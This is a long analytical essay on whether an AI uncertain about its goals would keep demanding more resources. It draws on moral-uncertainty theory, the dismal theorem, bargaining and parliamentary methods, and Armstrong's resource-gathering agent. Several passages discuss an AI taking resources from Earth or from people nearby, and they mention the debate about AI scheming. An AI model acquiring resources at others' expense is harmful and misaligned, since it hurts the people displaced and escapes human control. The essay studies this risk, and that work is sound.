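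Foellmi and Zweimüller describe a similar pattern in household demand. The share of American household budgets spent on food fell from 28 percent in 1950 to 14 percent in 2000, while the share spent on services rose from 21.8 to 43.9 percent. Once people had enough to eat, they moved on to other things. But in their model, demand keeps pace with rising productivity only if someone keeps introducing new goods. Similarly, the uncertain agent would need a steady supply of new interpretations, and if it stopped thinking of them, it would run out of interpretations to spend resources on.

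### When some interpretations cost more

In practice, interpretations differ in how many resources they take to satisfy. A machine could keep many promises to the dead for the cost of a few lawyers, while improving the lives of insects could use up any budget. The agent should therefore fund interpretations in order of credence per unit of resources, so an unlikely interpretation that needs few resources can come before a likely one that needs many.

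Suppose that less likely interpretations also cost more, with the i-th costing i^k units. Funding the first n takes about n^(k+1)/(k+1) units, and at that point one more unit buys an amount of credence proportional to n^(−s−k). Combining the two gives

η = (s + k)/(1 + k).

At s = 2, η is 2 when every interpretation needs the same amount of resources, 1.5 when the amount rises in proportion to rank, and 1.25 when it rises as the cube of rank. In the proportional case, 990 units cover only the first 44 interpretations and leave 1.4 percent unmet. If every interpretation needed the same amount, 990 units would leave about 0.06 percent unmet.

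Rising costs can create a heavy tail even where the credences have none. Suppose each interpretation on the list has half the credence of the one before but costs twice as much. The agent then has to double its budget to halve the unmet share, and η is 2. If each costs ten times as much as the one before, halving the unmet share takes ten times the budget, and η is about 1.3. An agent with quite concentrated beliefs can therefore have slowly falling demand if its outlying interpretations are costly enough, which is why the fourth premise includes "unlikely or costly" interpretations.

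The effect also works in the other direction. If the first interpretation needs one unit of resources and each later one needs half as much as the one before, two units are enough for the whole infinite list, so an endless list of possible goals doesn't imply endless demand. I can find no general reason why odd accounts of "good" should need more resources than ordinary ones, as the promises and the insects illustrate, so the direction of the effect depends on the particular list.

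### From charities to goals

The same mathematics is familiar from charitable giving. Suppose the amount of money a donor could spend at a cost-effectiveness above x is proportional to x^(−α). This is a Pareto distribution, the textbook power law, and α is its tail index. The donor funds the best opportunities first. Once the donor has spent an amount E, the best remaining opportunity has a cost-effectiveness proportional to E^(−1/α). Returns are then isoelastic, which is the economists' name for power-law marginal returns, with

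η = 1/α.

At α = 2, for example, a donor who has spent a hundred times as much gets a tenth as much from the next dollar.

Applied to goals, the model has interpretations instead of charities and credence per unit of cost instead of cost-effectiveness. Credences that fall as i^(−s), with equal costs, correspond to a tail index of 1/s, so both models give η = s. This mapping requires several assumptions. First, the supply of poor opportunities must never run out. This is plausible for charities, because there are endless ways to spend money badly, but an agent would have to keep finding interpretations of "good" to which it gives at least a little credence. Second, funding one interpretation must not change the value of funding the others, which fails when a single outcome satisfies several. Third, the agent must be able to rank the interpretations before it spends anything, and must learn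 nothing while spending that would change the ranking.

In 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy modeled returns at the charity evaluator GiveWell with η = 0.375, a tail index of about 2.7. Even if returns take the same form for an endless list of interpretations worth at most one point each, η can't be that low, because total utility would grow without limit. The list needs an η above 1, and so a tail index below 1. Only interpretations with much more than one point at stake could break this rule.

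### One goal that never satiates

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It makes a different argument for endless demand, one that doesn't depend on a tail. It imagines an AI that can mostly satisfy its strange goals with the energy from one nuclear power plant. If a single aspect of those goals can never be fully satisfied, the supplement argues, the AI will still prefer to use all the universe's remaining resources on that aspect.

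This is arithmetically correct. Once the satiable goals are fully met, another unit of resources still advances the insatiable one, so the marginal value of resources never reaches zero. The same is true for an uncertain agent that gives any credence at all to an insatiable interpretation.

This proves non-satiation, the weakest kind of unbounded demand. Anything stronger depends on how the returns of that one goal diminish. If they never diminish, the marginal value of resources never falls below a fixed positive level. If the goal instead has the CARA utility function 1 − e^(−x), after 50 units the next unit adds only about 1.2 × 10^−22 to utility. Both goals count as "not perfectly satisfied", but only the first would make an agent give up or risk much to get more.

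The supplement adds that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one will be hard or impossible to satisfy fully. If each of 300 goals had an independent 1 percent chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one would be 95 percent. But goals from the same training process are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower. An insatiable interpretation has even less influence on an agent that is uncertain about its goals, because the agent weights each interpretation by its credence in it.

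The conclusion that the AI would use everything also assumes that nothing else it values stands in the way. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that sparing humanity would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. In the one-unit model, suppose an agent has a million units and could take one more from someone, but gives a one-in-a-billion credence to an interpretation on which doing so would lose a full point. At s = 2, the extra unit is worth less than a thousandth of that expected loss, and the agent leaves it alone. At s = 1.1, the unit is worth about 24 times the expected loss, and the agent takes it. A power law can therefore support the conclusion that the agent takes more resources despite a competing value, which non-satiation alone can't support.

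Satiable goals don't guarantee safety either. If Anyone Builds It points out that an AI might be satisfied only with a whole galaxy, and that an AI content with a few solar systems would still start by extracting resources from Earth. How much the agent takes before it is satisfied therefore matters more to the people nearby than whether its demand has a limit.

### Whether real credences have heavy tails

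Everything so far assumes some list of credences. Nobody has measured how a capable agent spreads its credence over possible goals, and such an agent may not exist. Even if there are vastly many possible goals, that doesn't guarantee that the credences of the unlikely ones add up to a lot.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes the similar inference that AIs will probably become deceptive schemers because more possible goals lead to scheming than don't. In a parallel case it describes, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Among all the functions that fit those examples, the fraction that also do well on the other problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, yet networks trained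 this way do learn to add. The essay is about what training produces, not what an agent believes, but in both cases a large number of possibilities may have very little total probability.

Counting also gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. A machine with no evidence might give equal credence to "reduce suffering" and "increase happiness". If it then splits "increase happiness" into human and animal happiness and gives all three possibilities equal credence, its credence in "reduce suffering" falls from a half to a third, although it has no new evidence.

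The same problem affects My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever moral theory one finds most likely. In an example from Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, someone with 60 percent credence in consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, should eat meat under this rule. If that person then notices that consequentialism has two versions and gives each 30 percent, a rival theory becomes the most likely, and the person should eat salad instead. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) discusses a possible fix, which is to treat two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a situation where they prescribe different things.

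An expected-value maximizer doesn't need this repair, because splitting a theory into versions with the same utility function doesn't change any expected value. The one-unit model is vulnerable because it assigns a separate unit to every item on the list. Gustafsson mentions a case from the philosopher William MacAskill in which someone is nearly certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but unsure how much more. If we divide that doubt into a thousand versions, the model predicts demand for a thousand units, even if one program for the worst-off would nearly satisfy them all. To predict demand, we should count interpretations as separate only to the extent that they need separate resources.

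Demand can depend heavily on whether resources serve whole interpretations or separate answers. Suppose a machine's idea of "good" depends on twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether insects matter, and it is 90 percent sure of its answer to each, independently of the rest. These answers combine into about a million interpretations, and the likeliest has a credence of only 12 percent. If each combination needed its own unit, interpretations holding 13 percent of the machine's credence would still be unmet after 1,351 units, and about 1 percent after 21,700. But if each answer has its own separate payoff, 40 units cover both answers to every question and demand ends there. A commenter on What's Hard About Long Tails? made a similar objection to the claim that a self-driving car with 100 subsystems has a trillion places where six of them could interact badly, writing that the size of that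 number "doesn't make them likely, just numerous".

A more principled argument for heavy tails starts from simplicity. Many theorists of learning favor priors (credences held before any evidence) that give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A hypothesis whose shortest computer program is L bits long gets a credence of roughly 2^(−L). There are up to 2^L programs of that length, so the hypothesis ranks around 2^L in order of credence, and its credence is roughly one divided by its rank.

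Manin (2013), in *Zipf's law and L. Levin's probability distributions*, proposes this as an explanation of Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency in a language is about inversely proportional to its rank. Since 1/i has no finite sum, the actual prior has to fall a little faster, for example as 1/(i · (log i)²). If an agent's credences over goals followed that formula, its unmet share would shrink only as the inverse of the logarithm of its resources. Going from a thousand units to a million would halve the unmet share, and halving it again would take a trillion. The unmet share would fall more slowly than under any power law, and demand would be about as strong as it can get in the one-unit model.

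Manin's evidence is that the frequencies of number words in language roughly follow the expected pattern, with peaks at simple numbers such as a thousand and a million. This doesn't show that anyone's credences over goals follow the same pattern. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a related result about prediction with Solomonoff's prior, the best-known prior of this kind. When a computable process generates the data, a predictor using this prior makes few more errors in expectation than one that knows the process. Yet its confidence in the correct next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function, because it always gives some probability to simple alternatives that match the data so far and diverge later. An agent that learned its goals this way might soon act almost correctly and still give some probability to a very long tail of other interpretations.

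The weakness of the simplicity argument is that "simple" depends on the programming language. The LessWrong post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, which discusses value functions that AI training might produce, shows that choosing a suitable language can make the probability of any particular set of them arbitrarily high or low. A commenter also doubted that a simplicity prior suits values learned from massive amounts of data, because those values could be about as complex as the data.

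Changing the language changes each credence by at most a constant factor, so the far end of the tail keeps its shape, but the constant can be enormous. A language could reserve all but one part in 2^100 of its programs for a single interpretation and leave the others to share the remainder in the usual proportions. An agent with that prior would have a tail that shrinks just as slowly, but all its other interpretations together would be worth less than 10^−30 of a point, so almost any cost would stop it from acquiring a second unit.

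## Interpretations with enormous stakes, and rules that limit them

In the one-unit model, every interpretation is worth one point, so an unlikely interpretation counts for little on its own. But a decision that is nearly trivial under one real moral theory may affect trillions of lives under another, so an agent that averages over theories can end up following one it considers almost certainly wrong.

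Suppose the machine told to do what is good has 100 units of resources. It is 99 percent confident that "good" means looking after the people now alive, and 1 percent confident that it means creating as many happy lives as possible. If the first interpretation is right, spending x units on present people produces 1 − e^(−x) points, so the first few units do nearly all the good. If the second is right, every unit spent on new lives produces v points, without limit. With these credences fixed, the machine spends 4.6 units on present people at v = 1 and the rest on new lives. At v = 10, it spends only 2.3 units on present people. At v = 99 or above, it spends nothing on them, because any amount spent on them would yield less than 0.99 expected points per unit, while new lives yield at least 0.99.

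*Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that this happens systematically in population ethics, which asks how the number of people affects how good the world is. On the Total View, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being, and on the Average View, it is the average. On variable value views, each extra person adds less value as the population grows. On person-affecting views, only people who already exist, or who will exist whatever one decides, count.

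Greaves and Ord consider an agent that has some credence in each of these views and must decide whether to add a person of below-average well-being, whether to accept a risk of human extinction, and whether to settle other planets. As the number of people involved grows, the Total View's stakes stay fixed in the first case and grow without limit in the other two. The stakes on the views that disagree with it shrink toward zero or level off. The agent therefore acts as if the Total View were true when the population is large enough, however little credence it gives that view. Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering". Philosophers designed variable value views to follow the Total View in small populations and the Average View in large ones, but an agent that divides its credence between the Total View and the Average View tends to do the opposite.

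Overpowering could happen at realistic population sizes. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that the present generation could reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up a thousandth of its lifetime well-being. On a person-affecting view, this sacrifice loses the equivalent of seven million lives and gains nothing. On the Total View, it saves 700 million lives in expectation, for a net gain of 693 million. This gain is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so a 1 percent credence in the Total View balances a 99 percent credence in the person-affecting view. At 2 percent, the sacrifice has an expected gain of seven million lives. In their example about settling 100,000 planets, a credence of about 1 in 100 million in the Total View is enough for it to determine the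 choice.

The agent may want more people only if their lives would be good enough. Some philosophers hold critical-level views, on which an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above a certain level. An agent with 40 percent credence in the Total View and 10 percent in a critical level of 10 acts as if it had 50 percent credence in a critical level of 2, so it wants more people only if their well-being would be above 2. Since people need matter and energy, such an agent will also want more resources wherever it expects new lives to be above that level.

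Greaves and Ord accept that overpowering is sometimes absurd, since a minuscule credence that it is good to set cats on fire shouldn't determine anyone's decisions. But they think a reasonable person should give the Total and critical-level views at least about 1 percent credence, and they compare acting on that credence to insuring a house against an unlikely fire. They still think it is reasonable to see overpowering as an argument against maximizing expected value across moral theories.

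### Sums that don't converge

If the list of interpretations is endless, high stakes can also make a plan's expected value infinite. Suppose each interpretation has half the credence of the one before and twice as much at stake. Each then adds the same amount to the expected value of a plan that serves them all, so the total is infinite. The St Petersburg gamble has the same structure. It pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If credence falls as i^(−s) and stakes rise as i^t, where i is an interpretation's rank in the list, the total is finite only when s − t is greater than 1. When s = 2, for example, the total is infinite if stakes rise in proportion to rank.

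Infinite totals are hard to compare. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) mention the "Petrograd" gamble, which always yields one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble. Petrograd is clearly better, but both have the same infinite expected utility. If some of the stakes are negative, the total may not exist. For example, the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

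The problem also arises outside contrived gambles. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment, as an agent with a simplicity prior does. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only when that function is bounded.

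The proof compares how fast probabilities can fall with how fast stakes can rise. If all computer programs are listed in order, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs on a given input. B(n) exceeds any computable function infinitely often. De Blanc assumes that the agent's probabilities stay above some positive computable function, so they can't fall as fast as B(n) rises. Each program's output can then be turned into a hypothesis on which the agent receives at least that much utility. Infinitely many of these hypotheses have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value, so the expected utility sum can't converge. Credences that halve at each step satisfy De Blanc's assumption, so a thin tail of credences doesn't ensure convergence when stakes can grow this fast.

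de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and whose utility depends on what it perceives. If its utility is unbounded above in a computable way, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined. De Blanc suggests several ways out, such as considering fewer hypotheses, using an uncomputable utility function or making utility depend on something other than perceptions. The simplest is to bound the utility function.

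In De Blanc's proof, the agent is unsure about its environment, not its goal. The proof also applies to uncertainty about goals if the agent's list of possible interpretations includes ones with stakes as large as any program can specify, all measured on one scale. An agent could avoid the proof's conclusion by leaving such interpretations off its list.

De Blanc's result applies to every policy, including giving away all one's resources. The policies all tie if each has infinite expected utility, and the agent can't rank them if their expected utilities are undefined, so the result doesn't prove that the agent wants unlimited resources. The agent might still have a separate rule for preferring one plan to another when its outcome is better no matter what turns out to be true. That rule could lead it to prefer more resources to fewer, which is non-satiation, but wouldn't determine what it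 should give up to get them.

Finite expected utilities don't guarantee a best policy either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, with general utility functions. In one example, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but it always does better by waiting one more step. This can happen even with a bounded utility function, such as one that assigns 1 − 1/t to acting at step t and 0 to never acting.

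### The dismal theorem

Climate economics has a related result, known as the dismal theorem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that people can't learn enough from experience about the probabilities of extreme disasters, so their beliefs about future consumption still have a heavy, or "fat", tail of extreme losses. In his model, an extra unit of future consumption then has infinite expected value.

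The reason is how steeply the value of extra consumption rises as people become poorer. With relative risk aversion η, an extra unit is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c. If consumption falls to a fraction e^(−y) of its normal level, that value is multiplied by e^(ηy). The probability falls more slowly than any exponential as y grows, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite for any η above zero.

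Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem requires more than fat tails. The marginal value of consumption must also rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough for the agent's risk aversion. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k. Expected marginal utility is finite if η is below k + 1, and expected utility is finite if η is below k + 2. At k = 1, both are finite for an agent with η = 1.5, but expected marginal utility is infinite for an agent with η = 2.5.

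Nordhaus also finds the assumption about near-zero consumption unrealistic. It implies that a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Weitzman's remedy is to put a finite value on avoiding the end of civilization, similar to the value economists put on avoiding a death. That value might be very large, and policy would then depend heavily on it.

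Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies. If an asteroid could cause unlimited harm but nobody could prevent the worst collisions, those collisions would make no difference to what people should do. In other cases, extreme events could matter so much that no best policy exists. Suppose planners decide how far to build from an earthquake fault by ignoring any earthquake with less than a 1 percent chance per year, and arrive at 100 meters. Lowering the cutoff might give 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, without ever settling. Similarly, if an agent handled a divergent sum by ignoring interpretations below some credence, its demand for resources could depend on where it put the cutoff.

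The evidence on whether climate damages meet the theorem's conditions is mixed. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that the conditions are limited and that many kinds of uncertainty don't meet them. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates how fat the tail is in three climate-economy models and in previously published estimates of the cost of carbon emissions. Two of the models don't support the theorem, but the third does at low discount rates. The published estimates give it qualified support. Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to their technical form.

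The dismal theorem gives one more unit of resources an infinite value only while the agent could lose nearly everything. Once the agent has an amount ε that no disaster can take away, a further unit is worth at most ε^(−η). With η = 2 and a hundredth of a unit kept safe, the limit is 10,000. The theorem therefore gives the agent a very strong reason to secure a small reserve, but no reason to keep expanding it forever.

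A reserve wouldn't help if the agent were unsure how many resources its goal requires. Suppose an interpretation requires n units, so that a budget of R has utility −(n/R)²/2, which is the case η = 3. If the probability that n exceeds x falls in proportion to x^−1.5 for large x, n has a finite average but n² doesn't. Every budget then has an expected utility of minus infinity. More resources would be better whatever n is, but the agent again couldn't use expected utility to decide how much to give up for them.

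### Recklessness and timidity

Bounding the utility function prevents these sums from diverging, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that it has problems of its own. They call a theory reckless if it would give up any sure gain for any chance above zero, however small, of a large enough gain. This unlimited willingness to gamble is the strongest sense of unbounded demand. A theory is timid if, for some gain at some probability, it won't accept even a slightly lower probability of a larger gain, no matter how much larger.

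They illustrate the choice with a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each later ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a chance of less than one in 10^21. It seems reckless to take every trade, but timid to refuse any one of them. The only other option is to reject transitivity, the rule that if each ticket is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first.

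An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless if value has no upper bound and timid if it has one. Reckless agents prefer the St Petersburg gamble to each of its possible results, even though they know they will receive one of them. They also become obsessed with infinity. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a civilization can use its resources either to build a finite utopia or to look for a way to create infinite value. A reckless civilization would probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as it became more certain that the search was hopeless.

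A timid agent, which puts an upper bound on value, makes strange choices near that bound. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life takes someone almost to the limit. They would choose a coin flip between 10^10 happy years and one hour of misery over a coin flip between 10^80 happy years and two hours of misery. Such an agent might also see almost no value in helping a billion people out of poverty if people in distant galaxies had already brought the world close to its maximum value. It can even favor long shots. If the world is almost certainly near the limit, the agent might prefer an action that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true to one that helps everyone only if the theory is false.

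Ordinary moral intuition also gives some support to bounds. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a society of a hundred billion free and happy people, with little suffering. According to common sense, no possible future is good enough to justify giving up this society for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction.

A bound prevents an interpretation with 1 percent credence from adding more than 1 percent of its ceiling to the expected value of any plan. How the agent spends its resources still depends on how fast value approaches that ceiling. Suppose the machine with 100 units gets value from new lives at a rate that starts at 1,000 points per unit, with a ceiling of 50 points. If value rises as 50(1 − e^(−20x)), the machine spends only 4.9 units on new lives. If it rises as 50(1 − 1/(1 + 20x)), which approaches the same ceiling as a power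 law, the machine spends 87.4 units on them. The ceiling stops the machine from spending everything on new lives, but it can still spend most of its budget on an interpretation it thinks is probably wrong.

Bounding some interpretations isn't enough to prevent recklessness if others remain unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that compares gambles by expected utility, as each of its candidate theories does. The agent also prefers one gamble to another whenever some theory favors it and none opposes it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that this agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. One unbounded theory therefore makes the agent reckless, except in rare cases where theories cancel out exactly. The agent can avoid this only by giving unbounded theories zero credence or by combining theories differently.

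### Rescaling the interpretations

The simplest such change is to rescale the utility functions before averaging them, since the scores of different theories have no obvious common unit. Greaves and Ord compare a world of four people with an average well-being of 50 to a world of sixteen people with an average of 25. An agent with equal credence in the Total and Average Views might calculate that the second world is better, because it gains 200 on the Total View and loses only 25 on the Average View. But multiplying all the Average View's scores by a million would reverse the result without changing which world is better on that view.

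Range normalization scales the utility functions so that the difference between the best and worst options is the same for each. A large v for new lives then no longer makes a machine with 100 units to spend ignore present people. It spends 9.2 units on them whether v is 1 or 1,000. It still spends the other 90.8 units on new lives, because further spending on present people would do almost no good.

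The main difficulty is deciding which options to include. If the machine considers only its present budget, adding resources changes the scale, so the method gives no stable value for another unit. If it instead uses the largest budget it might ever have, say a trillion units, new lives would be worth at most 1 point, and spending a unit on them would have an expected value of 10^(−14). If acquiring each unit subtracted a billionth of a point, the machine would stop at about 21 units. But the value of another unit would never fall below 10^(−14), so if acquiring each unit subtracted less than that, the machine would keep acquiring them up to a trillion. With no largest budget, an unbounded utility function has no range, and the method can't be used.

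Variance normalization rescales the utility functions so that each has the same variance across a set of options. It can handle some unbounded utility functions, and Greaves and Ord note that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have argued that it is better than the range method. If every way of splitting the 100 units counts equally, the machine spends 10.6 units on present people. Weighting the options differently would change that number, and choosing the weights is the method's main difficulty. Rescaling also leaves an unbounded function unbounded, so by Harsanyi's theorem the agent remains reckless.

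Armstrong discusses rescaling in *When Goodharting is optimal* and in the comments below it. In the post, he acknowledges that every standard method introduces small distortions, but holds that rescaling entirely removes the bias toward goals that are easy to satisfy. He also gave rescaling as his answer to the commenter who expected slowly diminishing functions to dominate any average.

A different commenter's observation shows the limits of this answer. Multiplying a utility function by a constant affects an agent's choices in the same way as changing the agent's credence in that function. Rescaling can therefore correct for arbitrary units, so an interpretation gains no influence just because someone multiplied its scores by a hundred. But it doesn't change how quickly returns diminish. In the machine's case, if v falls from 1 to 0.001, spending on present people rises only from 4.6 units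 to 11.5, and everything beyond that still goes to new lives.

### Bargaining, voting and dividing the budget

Other proposals replace averaging with a procedure that gives each interpretation some protection. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, model moral theories as parties to a negotiation. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which compares each party's result with a disagreement point, the result it would get if negotiations failed. When credences determine bargaining power, the agent maximizes

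Σ pᵢ ln(uᵢ − dᵢ),

where uᵢ is the utility that interpretation i assigns to the plan and dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point. Multiplying all of an interpretation's scores by a constant has no effect on the result, so the size of v doesn't matter.

If failed bargaining would leave both interpretations with nothing, the machine uses 9.1 units for present people and 90.9 for new lives. Suppose it also uses this formula to judge how many resources to acquire. Once it has provided for present people, the marginal value of resources is about 0.01/R, where R is its budget. Bargaining has turned one interpretation's linear returns into logarithmic returns. The machine still always values more resources, but each extra unit is worth less as its budget grows.

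The main difficulty is choosing the disagreement point, since no real negotiation between moral theories can break down. The result also depends on whether the agent bargains over each decision separately or over its whole life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximizing expected value is the better approach, although bargaining is less easily dominated by unlikely theories with high stakes.

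Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea of Bostrom's. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Under majority voting, 99 delegates for present people could outvote the one delegate for new lives. Newberry and Ord also consider a rule that gives each proposal a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group could win such a vote, which gives it something to bargain with.

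If delegates voted without a deal, the machine would have a 99 percent chance of spending everything on present people and a 1 percent chance of spending everything on new lives. Both sides would prefer any deal that gave present people between 4.6 and 99 units to that gamble. Under the Nash formula, they would settle on the deal that gives present people 13.6 units. The parliament is more a family of methods than a single one, because the outcome depends on the voting rule and on what delegates can promise or threaten.

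Proportional division puts the strictest limit on an interpretation's share. Lloyd (2022), in *The Property Rights Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treats each theory as the owner of a share of the agent's resources proportional to the agent's credence in it, and lets the theories trade. In the machine's case, the interpretation about present people owns 99 units and the one about new lives owns 1, whatever the stakes. The two don't trade, because the second can't offer the first enough in return for any of its units.

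The table compares these rules for the machine when new lives are worth 1,000 points per unit. Each figure is the number of units the machine spends on present people, and the rest go to new lives.

| Rule | Budget of 100 units | Budget of 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without rescaling | 0 | 0 |
| Range normalization over available splits | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| Variance normalization over available splits | 10.6 | 24.4 |
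| Nash bargaining, nothing if talks fail | 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Nash bargaining, proportional-chance vote if talks fail | 13.6 | 23.0 |
| Proportional division | 99 | 990,000 |

Rescaling and bargaining keep present people from being ignored, but nearly all of a large budget still goes to new lives. That may be acceptable to someone who cares only about the more likely interpretation, since 18 units already achieve more than 99.99999 percent of the value possible under it. It is less reassuring to anyone whose resources the machine might take to enlarge the budget.

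Proportional division would limit spending on new lives to 1 percent of the budget, but it would be considerably less efficient. With a million units, the machine would spend 990,000 on present people, although nearly all of that spending would do no noticeable good. The rule also doesn't cover decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to risk human extinction, or cases where spending that is good under one interpretation is wrong under another. It limits each interpretation's share of the budget but doesn't limit the budget's size. If the machine can save and invest the shares, it could keep reinvesting the 1 percent for an interpretation under which more resources are always better, while spending the other share, until most of the resources were devoted to that interpretation.

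## Gathering resources before the goal is known

So far, the machine told to do what is good has had to spend its money before knowing what "good" means. Suppose instead that it will find out next year. Until then, it can't act on the right interpretation, but it can prepare by gathering resources.

Armstrong takes this situation to an extreme with what he calls a "pure resource gathering agent". The agent thinks its utility is equally likely to be v or −v, where v measures some feature of the world, and it will learn tomorrow which is correct. If v is the number of trees in a valley, planting or felling a tree today has an expected value of zero. But a tractor that can plant or fell 1,000 trees tomorrow is worth 1,000 points whichever utility turns out to be correct. The agent therefore spends today acquiring tractors and leaves the trees alone.

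If the agent were never going to learn whether it should plant or fell trees, the tractors would be worthless to it, because it would never have more reason to do one than the other. So an agent can want resources only because it might learn its goal later. This demand still has a limit. If the valley has half a million trees and room for a million, 500 tractors are enough to fill or clear it, and more would add nothing.

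What counts as a resource also depends on v. Armstrong notes that the agent would most want to become president of a committee that sets the value of v. A commenter objected that no agent with proper probabilities can be "completely ignorant" of its goal, since its best action will always depend on those probabilities. That is true, but the agent in the valley doesn't need complete ignorance, because the symmetry of its definite probabilities is enough to make planting and felling pointless today.

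### Paying for flexibility

Economists had studied the same behavior in people. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a set of options now and a single item from it later, much as a diner picks a restaurant before picking a dish. A person with a preference for flexibility thinks any set is at least as good as each of its subsets, and may like two sets combined better than either one alone. Kreps shows how to represent such choices as those of someone "uncertain about future tastes". In terms of candidate interpretations, a set of options A has the value

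V(A) = Σ pᵢ · max uᵢ(a),

where the maximum is over the options a in A. The agent finds the best option for each interpretation, then averages the results by credence.

For example, suppose the machine has 60 percent credence that its goal is to reduce suffering and 40 percent that it is to protect wild species, and will learn the answer in a year. Today it could build a hospital, worth 10 points if the goal is to reduce suffering, or buy a nature reserve, worth 10 points if the goal is to protect species. It could also keep its money and fund either one next year, when higher prices will reduce the benefit to 8 points. Building the hospital now has an expected value of 6, and buying the reserve now has an expected value of 4. Keeping the money has an expected value of 8, because the machine will make the right choice whichever goal it turns out to have.

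If the machine could buy only hospitals next year, its money would be worth 4.8 points, so the option of buying a reserve instead adds 3.2. Waiting is best unless the machine is more than 80 percent confident in one interpretation. But if the machine won't get an answer, its money will be worth only 4.8 points next year, and it should build the hospital today.

The 3.2 points measure the value of being able to choose rather than the value of a larger budget. If the whole budget R can go to whichever interpretation turns out to be right, the next unit is worth Σ pᵢ · uᵢ′(R), the probability-weighted average of its worth to agents certain of each interpretation. With N equally likely interpretations and the power-law returns used earlier, that average is R^(−η), the same as for an agent certain of its goal. The factor N^(η−1) disappears because the agent no longer splits its budget. With ten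 interpretations, expecting to learn the right one before spending cuts the marginal value of resources to a tenth at η = 2 and roughly triples it at η = 0.5.

Small shares matter again if the agent has to prepare for each interpretation separately. Doctors take years to train and can't do a forester's job. An agent that must divide its budget between training doctors and training foresters before it learns its goal faces the same calculation as an agent that will never learn it. The argument for unbounded demand therefore depends on how easily the agent can redirect its resources once it knows its goal. Money, energy and computing power are easy to redirect, so an agent that expects to learn its goal has less need for a separate stock of them for each interpretation.

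Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) write in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that Kreps later reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies. On that reading, an agent might keep spare resources for interpretations it hasn't thought of yet. This partly answers the worry that a real machine can't list every account of "good".

Dekel and colleagues, however, extend the theory to agents that sometimes prefer fewer options, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models a different reason for this preference. Its decision-makers expect others to compare their choices with what they could have achieved with perfect hindsight, so an extra option can make them look worse. An expected-value maximizer that trusts its future choices has neither reason to refuse a free option.

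An observer who sees an agent keeping its options open learns little about the goals it has in mind. Doubling pᵢ and halving uᵢ leaves V(A) unchanged, so the observer can't tell whether the agent thinks an interpretation is likely or thinks it is unlikely but very important. Ahn and Sarver (2013) prove that the observer can tell which by also seeing what the agent later chooses. They also describe agents that overlook some of their future tastes. Such an agent would keep too few options open.

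### Empowerment

Some AI researchers measure how empowered an agent is by counting the states of the world it could reach. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short paper from a research competition, points out two problems with this. Gaining a million new ways to make yourself suffer would add a million reachable states without making you more powerful. And someone holding a scrambled Rubik's cube could in principle reach any arrangement but may not know how.

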